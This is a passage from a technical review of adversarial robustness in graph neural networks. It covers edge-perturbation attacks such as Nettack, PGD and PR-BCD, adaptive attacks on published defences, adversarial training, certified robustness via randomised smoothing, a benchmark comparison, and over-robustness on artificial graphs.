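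### Changing words to hide a false edge

Neither method checks whether the features are genuine. In the four-node graph from the section on Nettack, the attacker adds the edge t–c and then adds word 2 to t. After the first change, t and c have no words in common, and either defence would remove the edge. After the second, their Jaccard index is 0.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.71, the same as for t and its genuine neighbour a. GCN-Jaccard with any threshold below 0.5 therefore keeps both edges. The added word also shifts the linear model's prediction, and the model still misclassifies t.

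If two nodes have ten words each and none in common, copying one word from one node to the other gives a Jaccard index of 0.05 and a cosine similarity of 0.095, the latter just below GNNGuard's cut-off. Copying two words raises these to 0.1 and 0.18, which brings the Jaccard index close to that of the genuine link in Wu and colleagues' example. GNNGuard's formula would still give node a five times the weight of node c, but the exponential step in the code reduces this to about twice.

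An attacker who can change only edges can, even more simply, connect the target to nodes of another class that already share a few words with it. The homophily term in Chen and colleagues' injection attacks exploits the same weakness. Any test of such a defence therefore needs an adaptive attack.

### Projected gradient descent on edges

Many adaptive attacks on graphs use projected gradient descent, or PGD. This method gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair. At each step, the attack moves all the numbers in the direction that raises its loss. The projection then replaces them with the closest set of numbers that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the budget Δ.

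Suppose the budget is one flip and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which total 1.8. The projection subtracts 0.267 from each, leaving 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. After the last step, the attack draws several sets of flips using the final probabilities and keeps the most harmful set that fits the budget. PGD can lower the probability of a flip that looked promising earlier, whereas Nettack and Metattack make changes one at a time and keep each one.

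PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, about 3.9 million on Cora-ML and 194 million on PubMed. In 2021 Simon Geisler and colleagues introduced a version for larger graphs called PR-BCD, short for projected randomised block coordinate descent. As Gosch and colleagues describe it, each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random block of pairs and treat all other pairs as unchanged.
2. Update the probabilities in the block by a gradient step.
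3. Project them so that they satisfy the budget.

The next round keeps the pairs with high probabilities and replaces the rest, which make up at least half of the block, with new random pairs. Memory use therefore depends mainly on block size rather than on the square of the number of nodes.

Gosch and colleagues' own attack, LR-BCD, limits the number of link changes at each node as well as in total. Its projection considers candidate flips from the highest value down and accepts each one only if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both end nodes. On most graphs, they set a node's budget to half its number of links, rounded down. A node with a single link therefore can't gain or lose any, which protects the low-degree nodes that Nettack tends to attach to its targets.

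### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues classified 49 published defences by method and chose seven to represent the range, usually the most cited in each category. They chose them before running any experiments. Their attacker knows the model, its parameters, the data and the defence. The table shows how they adapted their attacks to each of the seven defences.

| Defence | What it does | How the attack adapts |
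|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Uses only edges that pass the filter |
| GNNGuard | Weights neighbours by similarity | Computes gradients even for edges below the cut-off |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | Prefers edges that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Attacks several models trained from different random starts |
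| RGCN | Represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain values less weight | Follows the gradient directly, with one constant changed for stability |
| GRAND | Trains on copies in which random nodes lose their features | Keeps the random choices fixed during the attack |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Starts from a graph that already harms another model |

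The general procedure for attacking a defence starts with tests that need little computation, such as reusing changes that fool a similar model or trying each flip near a target node on its own. Gradient attacks come next. If a defence contains steps with no useful gradient, the attacker replaces or removes them during the search, but always runs the final test on the complete defence.

SVD-GCN shows how much a suitable replacement can matter. It approximates the adjacency matrix using only its strongest patterns, which removes many of the edges that Nettack adds. The gradient of this approximation is very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore keep the approximation of the clean graph fixed and multiply each possible change by a weight that estimates how much of it would survive:

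LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W.

LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA contains the edge changes, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weights in W are high for nodes that contribute strongly to the graph's main patterns. The resulting attack often adds links to nodes with many neighbours. Developing a first version of the attack took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

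A global attack, such as TDGIA, needs a loss that keeps it from wasting changes on nodes the model already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly used margin-based losses that level off once a node is clearly misclassified. For poisoning, they combined PGD with Metattack's approach of computing gradients through the training process. The resulting attack, Meta-PGD, was often stronger than Metattack.

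### How much robustness remained

The experiments used Citeseer and a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, smaller than the version most earlier studies used. They covered targeted and global attacks, made before and after training. To be fair to the defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the defences' settings to improve robustness without losing clean accuracy, and did the same for the undefended GCN.

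They summarise each model's results over many budgets in one score. For targeted attacks, the score is the area under the curve of the share of correct predictions against budget. For global attacks, it includes only the area above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores edges, since a defender would do better to discard the graph if accuracy fell below that level.

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. The difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The score adds up results over many budgets and, for global attacks, starts from the features-only level, so a 40% lower score doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

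Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was below 24% after changes to 2% of the edges (about 100). GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC were still more robust than the GCN in some settings, but by less than their original papers reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML, so a result on one citation graph doesn't reliably hold even on another.

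Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This works against GNNGuard because it can reduce the influence of a false neighbour but cannot give weight to a genuine link that has been deleted.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that weaker tests remain relevant to security, because real attackers will seldom know a defence in such detail. But the original papers presented their methods as robust in general, and the adaptive results are better evidence about that claim. Jaccard-GCN's filter is also simple enough that an attacker might well guess it.

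All these attacks changed only edges. Of the seven defences, only SVD-GCN was also meant to protect features, and in preliminary tests it was hardly better than a GCN, even against feature attacks that were not adapted to it. Mujkanovic and colleagues left joint attacks on edges and features for future work, partly because there is no agreed way to count both kinds of change in one budget. Changing a word in a node's features can hide a false edge from a similarity filter, so the results may still overstate how well such filters would resist a joint attack.

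### Reusing the attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs their attacks produced, so that others can test a new defence on them without first designing an attack. Graphs altered to fool ProGNN also considerably reduced the accuracy of several other models. If a defence loses its advantage on any of the graphs, it isn't robust in the worst case.

Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more damage than any attack transferred from another model. SVD-GCN, which the adaptive attack broke completely, would have partly passed if the collection had not included graphs designed for it. Testing on the collection can therefore expose a weak defence quickly, but it can't replace an adaptive attack.

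### Adversarial training with unseen test nodes

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, which they thought needed a study of its own. Gosch and colleagues provide one. The method looks for weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst graph an attacker could produce:

min_θ max_{G′} Σ_i ℓ( f_θ(G′)_i , y_i ),

where G′ is any graph within the attacker's budget and the sum covers the labelled nodes. In practice, each training step attacks the current model and then updates the weights on the attacked graph. The model doesn't need a rule about which edges are suspicious, because it learns from the changes that currently harm it.

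The opening section explained how a model in the transductive setting can appear robust by memorising the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues showed that ordinary training methods can produce this outcome without anyone storing the graph. They used a model called GPRGNN:

Z = softmax( Σ_k γ_k Âᵏ H ).

GPRGNN uses an ordinary neural network to compute node representations H from the features alone. The learned number γ_k then controls how much the model uses neighbours k steps away, so a model in which only γ₀ is nonzero ignores edges entirely. When GPRGNN was trained on Cora against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained, with predictions from the clean graph as extra labels, its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks. This happened because the model had memorised which features went with which predicted label, and the test nodes were among the nodes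 it had memorised.

For their main experiments, Gosch and colleagues therefore removed the test nodes, 10% of the graph, before training. They then added these nodes back and attacked the graph. A model can't do well on this inductive test by memorising labels for the test nodes, because those nodes were absent during training.

The table shows accuracy on Citeseer under PR-BCD, which attacked each model directly. Adversarial training used the same attack with a budget of 20%.

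| Model | No attack | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 51.7 | 38.0 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 72.0 | 57.0 | 43.8 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 55.3 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.6 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

Under attack, adversarial training improved the GCN's accuracy by only 5 or 6 points, but it improved GPRGNN's by 12 points at the smaller budget and 18 at the larger one. A GCN mixes neighbours in a fixed way, so training can change only its other weights. In GPRGNN, training can also change how much the model relies on the graph. Results were similar on Cora-ML, where an attack with a 25% budget reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 38.0% for an ordinary GCN and from 82.5% to 69.0% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

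These budgets are percentages of the links around the test nodes, not of all edges in the graph. The attacker therefore makes fewer changes than the same percentages of all edges would allow, but can concentrate them where they affect the test nodes.

Adversarial training also helped on Squirrel, a graph with strong heterophily, where feature similarity would be little help in judging edges. An attack with a 25% budget reduced the GCN's accuracy from 41.9% to 6.9% and the adversarially trained GPRGNN's from 38.4% to 28.9%, although the 28.9% figure had a standard error of 9 points.

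A model can become robust to edge attacks by using edges less. On a small social network, Gosch and colleagues found that GPRGNN almost ignored the graph when they trained it against edge attacks with no limit on changes per node. With such a limit, it still used the connections. They recommend choosing the permitted changes carefully, because the attack used in training affects what the model learns as well as its robustness. A model that relies less on edges must depend more on features, but none of these tests changed features.

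### Guarantees from random copies of the graph

A certificate proves that no attack within a given limit can change a prediction, which tests against particular attacks cannot show. Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for any classifier. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the graph and outputs the most common prediction.

Consider noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and never adds one. Suppose an attacker adds r edges. With probability 0.8^r, the noise deletes all of them, and what remains is a random copy that the clean graph could equally have produced. If a class had a share p of the votes on the clean graph, it therefore keeps at least

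p · 0.8^r

on the attacked graph, however the classifier works. The prediction is safe if this exceeds one half. For three added edges, the class needs more than 97.7% of the votes on the clean graph. For four, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, used noise that flips every possible edge, present or absent, with the same probability. They measured certified accuracy, the share of nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly when an attacker changes up to a given number of edges. For a GCN on Cora, certified accuracy was 55% when the attacker could add or delete up to five edges, 50% for ten and 49% for fifteen. The guarantee covers only changes to edges.

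Random noise that adds and deletes edges with equal probability works badly on graphs, because almost all pairs of nodes are unlinked. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) calculate that a flip probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random edges on Cora-ML, where the average node has about six real ones. They instead use separate probabilities for adding and deleting, so the noise can delete a large share of the existing edges, or of the words in the node features, while adding very few.

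This made a large difference for word changes. The table shows the average number of changes, anywhere in the graph, for which a GCN's prediction was guaranteed to stay the same. Only one kind of change is allowed in each column.

| Noise | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10%, delete 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Add 1%, delete 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Add 1%, delete 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Add 0%, delete 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

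These guarantees are small for an entire graph. The average Cora-ML paper has about 51 words, so even the largest guarantee covers fewer than half the words of one paper. Bojchevski and colleagues found that robustness to edge changes is harder to certify than robustness to word changes, and that edge additions are the hardest. They conclude that none of the models they tested is really robust, especially to edge changes.

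Gosch and colleagues used the same method to test adversarial training on Citeseer. An ordinary GCN had a certified accuracy of 1.7% for three added edges and 4.8% for five deleted ones. The adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 70.7% in both cases, close to its smoothed version's accuracy of 71.2% with no attack.

The noise in this test deleted 60% of the real edges and added at least 20 random edges per node. A model that is still 71% accurate under these conditions probably gets most of its information from the features. The guarantee is valid, but it holds partly because the model makes little use of the graph.

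### A joint guarantee for edges and words

Bojchevski and colleagues also provide a certificate for changes to both A and X. It uses independent noise for the edges and the words, with different probabilities, and keeps separate limits for edges added, edges deleted, words added and words deleted. The proof needs to consider only the entries that the attacker changes. It groups the possible random copies by how many of these entries the noise flips. For a_A added and d_A deleted edges, and a_X added and d_X deleted words, the number of groups is

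( a_A + d_A + 1 ) · ( a_X + d_X + 1 ).

The number doesn't depend on the size of the graph, which makes the certificate practical to compute.

On Cora-ML, they set the noise to delete 40% of edges and 60% of words, and to add each absent edge or word with a probability of 0.00002. They found the joint guarantees slightly weaker than guarantees for one kind of change alone, and additions were again the hardest to cover. They present the results as heat maps and don't list the sizes of the guarantees, but the noise settings determine what share of the votes each guarantee requires. The table gives these shares for the simplest form of the certificate, in which the winning class must keep more than half of the votes.

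| Change to the graph | Required share of votes |
|---|---|
| One word deleted | 70% |
| One edge deleted | 80% |
| One word added | 83.3% |
| One edge added | 99.998% |
| One edge and one word added | 99.9986% |

Guaranteeing a prediction against one added edge is far harder than against one added word because the noise removes an added edge only 40% of the time. Since this is less than half, the proof must also rely on the very few random copies in which the noise adds that same edge to the clean graph. The guarantee fails if 17 in a million votes go to another class, or 15 in a million if the attacker also adds a word. The difference between edges and words partly reflects the choice of noise, so it doesn't measure how much more harmful an added edge is.

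For deletions, the requirement has a simple form. To cover d_A deleted edges and d_X deleted words, the winning class needs a share of votes greater than approximately

1 − ½ · 0.4^(d_A) · 0.6^(d_X).

Bojchevski and colleagues used a million random copies and a confidence level of 99%. Even if all the copies agree on a node's label, these settings guarantee the prediction against at most about 12 deleted edges, 22 deleted words, or a combination such as six edges and 11 words. The guarantee is smaller when fewer copies agree.

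A guarantee against deletions can also show that an attacker's additions did not change a prediction, which is useful because most attacks add edges. If the graph that the defender sees already contains false edges and words, deleting them would restore the clean graph. When the certificate covers that many deletions, the smoothed model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph.

### Attacks outside the guarantees

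This reasoning covers evasion but not poisoning, because smoothing takes the trained classifier as fixed. The voting scheme in the section on Metattack defends against edge poisoning, but it requires unaltered features, so it doesn't cover poisoning that changes both edges and features.

The limits are also small compared with the budgets in most attack studies. A global attack with the usual 5% budget can change 399 edges on Cora-ML, over 30 times the most deletions the joint certificate could cover with these settings. A targeted attack on a paper with three links needs only a few added edges, but the certificate requires almost complete agreement to cover additions.

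The certificate also does not cover node injection, because it counts changes to matrices of a fixed size and a new node adds a row to each. Nor does it cover continuous features, such as the text embeddings in the previous section. Bojchevski and colleagues extend their method from binary data to any fixed set of categories, but an embedding can change by any amount, and rewriting one sentence may alter every number in it.

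A certificate guarantees only that a prediction stays the same, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample. Raising that level, or covering more changes, takes more random copies. The method treats the classifier as a black box and does not use the fact that neighbouring nodes often have related predictions. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest that using it could lead to stronger guarantees.

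## How much of the reported damage is real

Most damage figures come from the groups that designed the attacks, and each chose its own targets, data splits and victim models. Favourable choices can make an attack look stronger than it is. The figures also count every changed prediction as an error, which is doubtful when the attacker has replaced most of a node's links.

### One set of rules for every attack

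In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues describe several choices that distort comparisons. Many studies gave the victim model fixed settings, although someone who meant to use the model would tune it. The study that introduced PR-BCD didn't compare it with Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs. Several other studies copied Nettack's method of choosing targets, which ignores how many links a node has.

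Their own procedure is the same for every attack:

1. Divide the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each split, try many settings for the victim on the clean graph and keep the one that does best on the validation nodes. For a GCN, this meant 2,187 combinations. Tune the attackers' surrogates in the same way.
3. Train the victim three times with these settings. Each time, choose 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
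4. Attack each target separately with one to five edge changes, and check the victim's prediction both before and after retraining on the altered graph.

The 50 targets are five groups of ten nodes: those with the most links, the fewest links, the highest classification margin, and the lowest classification margin, plus ten chosen at random. Each result averages 750 attacks. The study took 453,461 training runs on six graphs, 354,501 of them for tuning.

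The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified. GOttack is similar to Nettack but runs faster and considers only some of the possible edges. The baseline is a nearly random attack, described below. Cora is homophilous, while Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages and the links between them.

| Attack | Cora, 1 change, no retraining | Cora, 1 change | Cora, 5 changes | Squirrel, 1 change | Chameleon, 1 change |
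|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 63.1 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 | 13.6 | 27.1 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 64.8 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 31.7 | 58.5 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| Baseline | 13.2 | 15.5 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 35.6 |

On Cora, a single edge change by any of the six published attacks made the GCN misclassify roughly 26% to 33% of the targets, about twice as many as the baseline did. But the published attacks hardly differ from one another. After retraining, their results lie within about 4 percentage points, while the standard deviation for a single attack is 3.6 to 7.2 points.

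Tuning the victim model affected the misclassification rate more than the choice among these attacks did. The rate changed by 5.2 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. For SGA against GIN, another type of graph neural network, the average difference after retraining was 15 points. An author who compares a new attack on one victim with an old attack on another could easily mistake such a difference for a better attack.

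The benchmark also confirms that Nettack's changes remain effective after retraining. One change by Nettack caused an average of 27.8% of targets to be misclassified before retraining and 32.5% after, across three citation graphs and four undefended models.

### A baseline without a model or labels

Ngo and colleagues designed the baseline, L¹D-RND, as a check on more complicated methods. It adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and picks the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and picks the one with the largest sum of feature values across itself and its own neighbours. It uses no labels, surrogate model or gradients. It attacked 50 Cora targets with one change each in 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

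The baseline ranked last against undefended models on the citation graphs. This makes sense for a GCN, whose scaling gives very little weight to a new neighbour with many links. But on all three graphs, with one change and no retraining, the baseline was the strongest attack against PNA, a model that combines several ways of summarising a node's neighbours.

The baseline also did surprisingly well against defences. Against GRAND, which trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features removed, it was the strongest attack in 26 of 30 comparisons. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences may prepare for sophisticated attacks and generalise badly to simple ones. I think the choice of surrogate is at least as likely an explanation. The published attacks picked edges that would fool a GCN or a similar surrogate, and those needn't be the edges that fool GRAND. Either way, GRAND's resistance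 to the other six attacks overstates its robustness, since a real attacker could use the baseline too.

### Nodes with many links

High-degree nodes were much harder to attack. On the citation graphs, attacks on undefended models succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. The next table shows the average misclassification rate on Cora by number of links, for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD without retraining.

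| Links | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified (%) | 88 | 79 | 61 | 31 | 6 |

Taking node degree into account when choosing targets lowered attack success rates by about 10 points on average, and by 15 on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations systematically overstated the strength of attacks and the fragility of the models.

This is only partly fair to the earlier work. The original Nettack tests allowed more changes for well-connected targets, and the attack succeeded on nearly all of them, while the benchmark allows at most five changes for every node. Both results are consistent with an attacker needing more changes to outweigh more neighbours. A fixed limit shows how much protection links provide when the attacker can make few changes, and raising the limit for well-connected nodes hides that protection.

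The benchmark's average also differs from the success rate for a typical node, because it overrepresents difficult targets. A fifth of its targets are the ten best-connected nodes in the test set, and another fifth are the ten with the highest margins. Most Cora papers have only a few links, so a random sample would include far fewer of these difficult targets.

### Graphs where linked nodes differ

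Nettack had the best average rank of the seven attacks on homophilous graphs (1.64) but the second worst on heterophilous graphs (5.48). FGA ranked better on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones (1.92 versus 3.10), as did the baseline (2.33 versus 6.27). A ranking from citation graphs is therefore weak evidence of how the same attacks would do on a graph where linked nodes usually differ in class.

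It is unclear why Nettack fails on Squirrel. Its linear surrogate can't be the whole reason, because SGA also uses one and still fooled the GCN on about half of the targets. GOttack, which scores edges in much the same way as Nettack, also did badly on Squirrel. This suggests that the scoring or the restrictions on permitted edges contribute to the failure, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

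The success of the other attacks is just as puzzling. A single change by PR-BCD fooled the GCN on 70% of the targets in Squirrel, although one more link should make little difference there. The graph has 217,073 edges between 5,201 pages, so a typical page already has dozens of links. The tuning may be partly responsible, because it allowed the GCN to add up its neighbours' vectors or take their maximum, and with either rule a single unusual neighbour can have a large effect. The baseline's results on Squirrel had a standard deviation of 27 points, which would fit victim models using different rules on different splits.

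### A graph of 169,343 papers

The largest graph in the benchmark is ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. Ngo and colleagues set a limit of 120 hours, and only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline completed the tests. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target for one change, or more than 17 hours for a single set of 50 targets. FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a value for every pair of nodes, nearly 29 billion in all.

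Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt that most attacks are practical on real networks. But size alone doesn't protect a graph. SGA, which searches only near the target, took about half a second per target. One change by SGA made the retrained GCN misclassify 36.7% of its targets, more than any attack achieved on Cora. With five changes, the rate was 58.7% for the GCN and 74.7% for GraphSAGE. These results come from a single data split, so they are less certain than those for the smaller graphs.

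### What the ranking of defences means

The benchmark also covers nine defences. GNNGuard, which gives dissimilar neighbours less weight, was clearly the best on the citation graphs. With one edge change, models using it misclassified an average of 5.0% of targets before retraining and 5.9% after.

On Chameleon, GNNGuard did even better, with an error rate of zero against every attack at every budget, because it had deleted every edge in the graph. Changing edges can't affect the predictions of a model that uses none, but such a model also gets no benefit from the graph. The error rate doesn't reflect this drawback, because it is measured only on targets that the model classified correctly before the attack.

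The results for Squirrel look odd too. GNNGuard misclassified 35.73% of the targets under PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and the baseline, with and without retraining, whether the attacker changed one edge or five. The number of changed edges therefore doesn't explain these errors.

Both cases make me doubt the broader finding that defences work better on heterophilous graphs. Ngo and colleagues report average error rates of 16% to 23% for defended models on these graphs, compared with 20% to 41% on homophilous graphs, and suggest that heterophilous graphs resist attack better. But without a defence, the first edge change did more damage on heterophilous graphs, and a defence can lower its error rate simply by discarding edges. According to the paper, the best defence on these graphs is RUNG, which limits the influence of neighbours with very different features. With one edge change, RUNG kept error rates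 at or below 3% before retraining, but FGA raised them to 20.5% on Squirrel after retraining.

None of these rankings reflects attacks tailored to each defence. Ngo and colleagues leave such attacks out because they want to represent attackers and defenders who don't know each other's methods. They did run one version of PR-BCD directly on defended models, and describe the difference from the usual version as marginal. However, an attack that only follows gradients can miss GNNGuard's weaknesses, so Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted theirs to its cut-off.

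The ranking is therefore useful for someone who expects attackers to use existing tools designed for ordinary GCNs. It doesn't show that GNNGuard would remain ahead of GRAND or RUNG if attackers studied all three. The ranking is also based only on edge attacks.

### Checking whether the right answer changed

Even a fair comparison of attacks can't establish whether a changed prediction is an error, because nobody has a formula for the correct label on a real graph. This concern led Dai and colleagues to delete only one edge per target.

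Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, got around this by using artificial graphs. They generated the graphs with a known random process, so they could compute the best possible classifier and check its answer before and after an attack. The process, a contextual stochastic block model, creates each node in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose one of two classes.
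2. Draw 21 feature values from bell curves centred on the average for that class.
3. Link the node to each earlier node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

With 1,000 nodes, these probabilities give each node about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, as in Cora. K is the distance between the two class averages, in standard deviations of the features. When K is 0.1, the features are almost useless for identifying the class, but when K is 5, they are enough to identify it 99.3% of the time.

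The best classifier chooses the more likely class given everything it can see. Gosch and colleagues add a new node to a graph whose other labels are all known. If the two classes are equally large, the logarithm of the odds for class 1 against class 2 is

2 μ·x / σ² + 1.44 ( n₁ − n₂ ).

Here x is the new node's feature vector, μ and −μ are the class averages, σ is the standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neighbours in each class. The 1.44 follows from the two link probabilities and means that each neighbour multiplies the odds for its own class by about 4.2. Adding a neighbour from the wrong class has the same effect as removing one from the right class.

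The formula also lets us compare the influence of features and edges. An average node's features contribute K²/2 towards its true class. All 21 features together count as much as about a third of an edge for K = 1, and about three edges for K = 3.

A class 1 node might have three neighbours in class 1, one in class 2, and average features for K = 1. Its log-odds of being in class 1 are then 0.5 + 2 × 1.44 = 3.38, a probability of 97%. Two false links to class 2 nodes reduce this to 62%, and a third reduces it to 28%, which makes class 2 the best answer. If the node had average features for K = 3 instead, it would take six false links.

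The next table shows how often this happens. The last four columns give the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changes when the attacker adds that many links to nodes of the other class.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | 1 link | 3 links | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
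| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The last column uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments. For K = 1, the best prediction has changed for nearly every node by the time the attacker has used the full budget. When Gosch and colleagues let Nettack choose the changes instead, the best prediction still changed for 90.1% of nodes. A model that changes its prediction at that point is doing what the best classifier would do, but an ordinary evaluation counts this as a successful attack.

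Nettack's degree test doesn't prevent this. Gosch and colleagues take one edge inside each of two classes and swap an endpoint between them, so that both edges now cross between the classes. Every node keeps the same degree, so the test detects no change, even when repeated swaps turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

### Models that stay the same for too long

A model can also fail by keeping its prediction after the best answer has changed, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. They call an altered graph a true adversarial example if the model changes its prediction while the best answer stays the same. Both definitions require the model to agree with the best classifier on the clean graph.

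To measure this, they count how many edge changes a model withstands at each node and divide by the node's degree. Let R be the average of this number, and R_valid the same average when counting stops at the point where the best answer changes. Over-robustness is then

1 − R_valid / R,

the share of the measured robustness that lies beyond that point.

The table gives this share as a percentage, for an attack budget equal to the target's degree. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges, starting from the GCN's predictions where labels are missing.

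| Model | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 1 | Weak attack, K = 3 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 1 | Nettack, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 35.6 | 30.7 | 9.9 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 9.9 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 25.7 | 5.2 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

For K = 1, over a quarter of the GCN's apparent robustness under the weak attack came from keeping its prediction after the best answer had changed, compared with only 6% under Nettack. This suggests that Nettack usually fooled the GCN before the best answer changed, so the damage was real when the prediction flipped. The problem arises when the attack then uses the rest of its budget and the model is judged on the final graph.

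The features-only model withstands every edge attack because it does not use the graph. It would get a perfect score on conventional tests, yet it has the highest over-robustness in the table. Those tests may also overrate GNNGuard on Chameleon and any defence that becomes robust by using edges less. Gosch and colleagues themselves ask what kind of robustness defences improve.

Label propagation helped partly because the GCN performed poorly on these graphs without it. At K = 0.5, the GCN was 71.5% accurate alone and 86.1% accurate with label propagation, while the best possible classifier reached 90.3%. An ordinary GCN doesn't use the known labels of a node's neighbours when it makes a prediction, and here those labels carried most of the information. When features were more informative, label propagation lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one percentage point.

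Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this setting, as long as the permitted models include the best classifier. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, since the best classifier changes its prediction exactly when it should. The proof doesn't guarantee that training a GCN will find such a model.

The older measure is less misleading for comparing models than it might seem from these percentages. Gosch and colleagues found that it ranked models in the same order as the corrected measure when attacks were strong, though the order could change considerably when they were weak.

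### Whether this applies to real graphs

One objection is that real graphs don't come from this process. The artificial graphs have two classes, features with a bell-shaped distribution, and edges that form independently. They also lack the few very well-connected nodes that many real networks have.

Gosch and colleagues reply that the model's most important property is that the large majority of nodes have few links, and that this is even more pronounced in Cora. They repeated the experiments with a second model that does produce very well-connected nodes and found similar over-robustness. Adding Nettack's degree test made almost no difference in that second model.

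Gosch and colleagues also tested a GCN on real citation graphs, where they had no best classifier to compare it with. On Cora-ML, they linked each target to the most similar papers from one other class until the prediction changed. Half of the papers with a single citation kept their predicted class after more than ten false citations were added. They conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. As in the artificial graphs, adding label propagation made those predictions less resistant with little effect on accuracy.

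This doesn't contradict the benchmark's finding that strong attacks fool models on 88% of Cora's single-link nodes. Gosch and colleagues chose similar papers, while Nettack searches for the most harmful ones. But the experiment is weak evidence of over-robustness, because a paper's words might justify keeping the original prediction even after ten misleading citations.

How far the results on artificial graphs apply to a real graph depends on which K best matches it. One rough way to match them is by how much the edges add to accuracy. On Citeseer, the edges added at most about four points over a features-only model, similar to the gap at K = 3. On Cora, they added more than 20 points, closer to the gap at K = 1. The comparison is loose because the real graphs have more classes and far fewer known labels. If it holds at all, a budget of degree + 2 would change the best answer for about half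 of the nodes on a graph like Citeseer and for nearly all of them on one like Cora.

By the same comparison, most of the damage from a single edge is probably real. In the benchmark, one change fooled the GCN on about 30% of its Cora targets. One false link changed the best answer for at most 14% of nodes in any of the artificial graphs, including those with almost useless features. The two percentages come from different sets of nodes, so the comparison is not exact.

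A deeper problem is that this definition of over-robustness judges a model against the best guess from the visible data, which can differ from a node's true class. In the artificial graphs, the process chooses each node's class at random before drawing its edges, so an attacker who adds false edges can change the best guess but not the class. False citations, for example, don't change a paper's topic, so a model that keeps predicting the true topic is correct even if it is over-robust by this definition.

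For other data, the classifier's changed prediction may be the better one. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to avoid detection. The account's new connections are evidence of the takeover, and a classifier that ignores them will miss it. Whether the same edge changes are misleading therefore depends on the application.

The artificial experiments cover only changes made to a newly added node's edges after training. They don't measure how often poisoning the training graph or changing a node's words alters the correct class.

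### Damage that leaves accuracy unchanged

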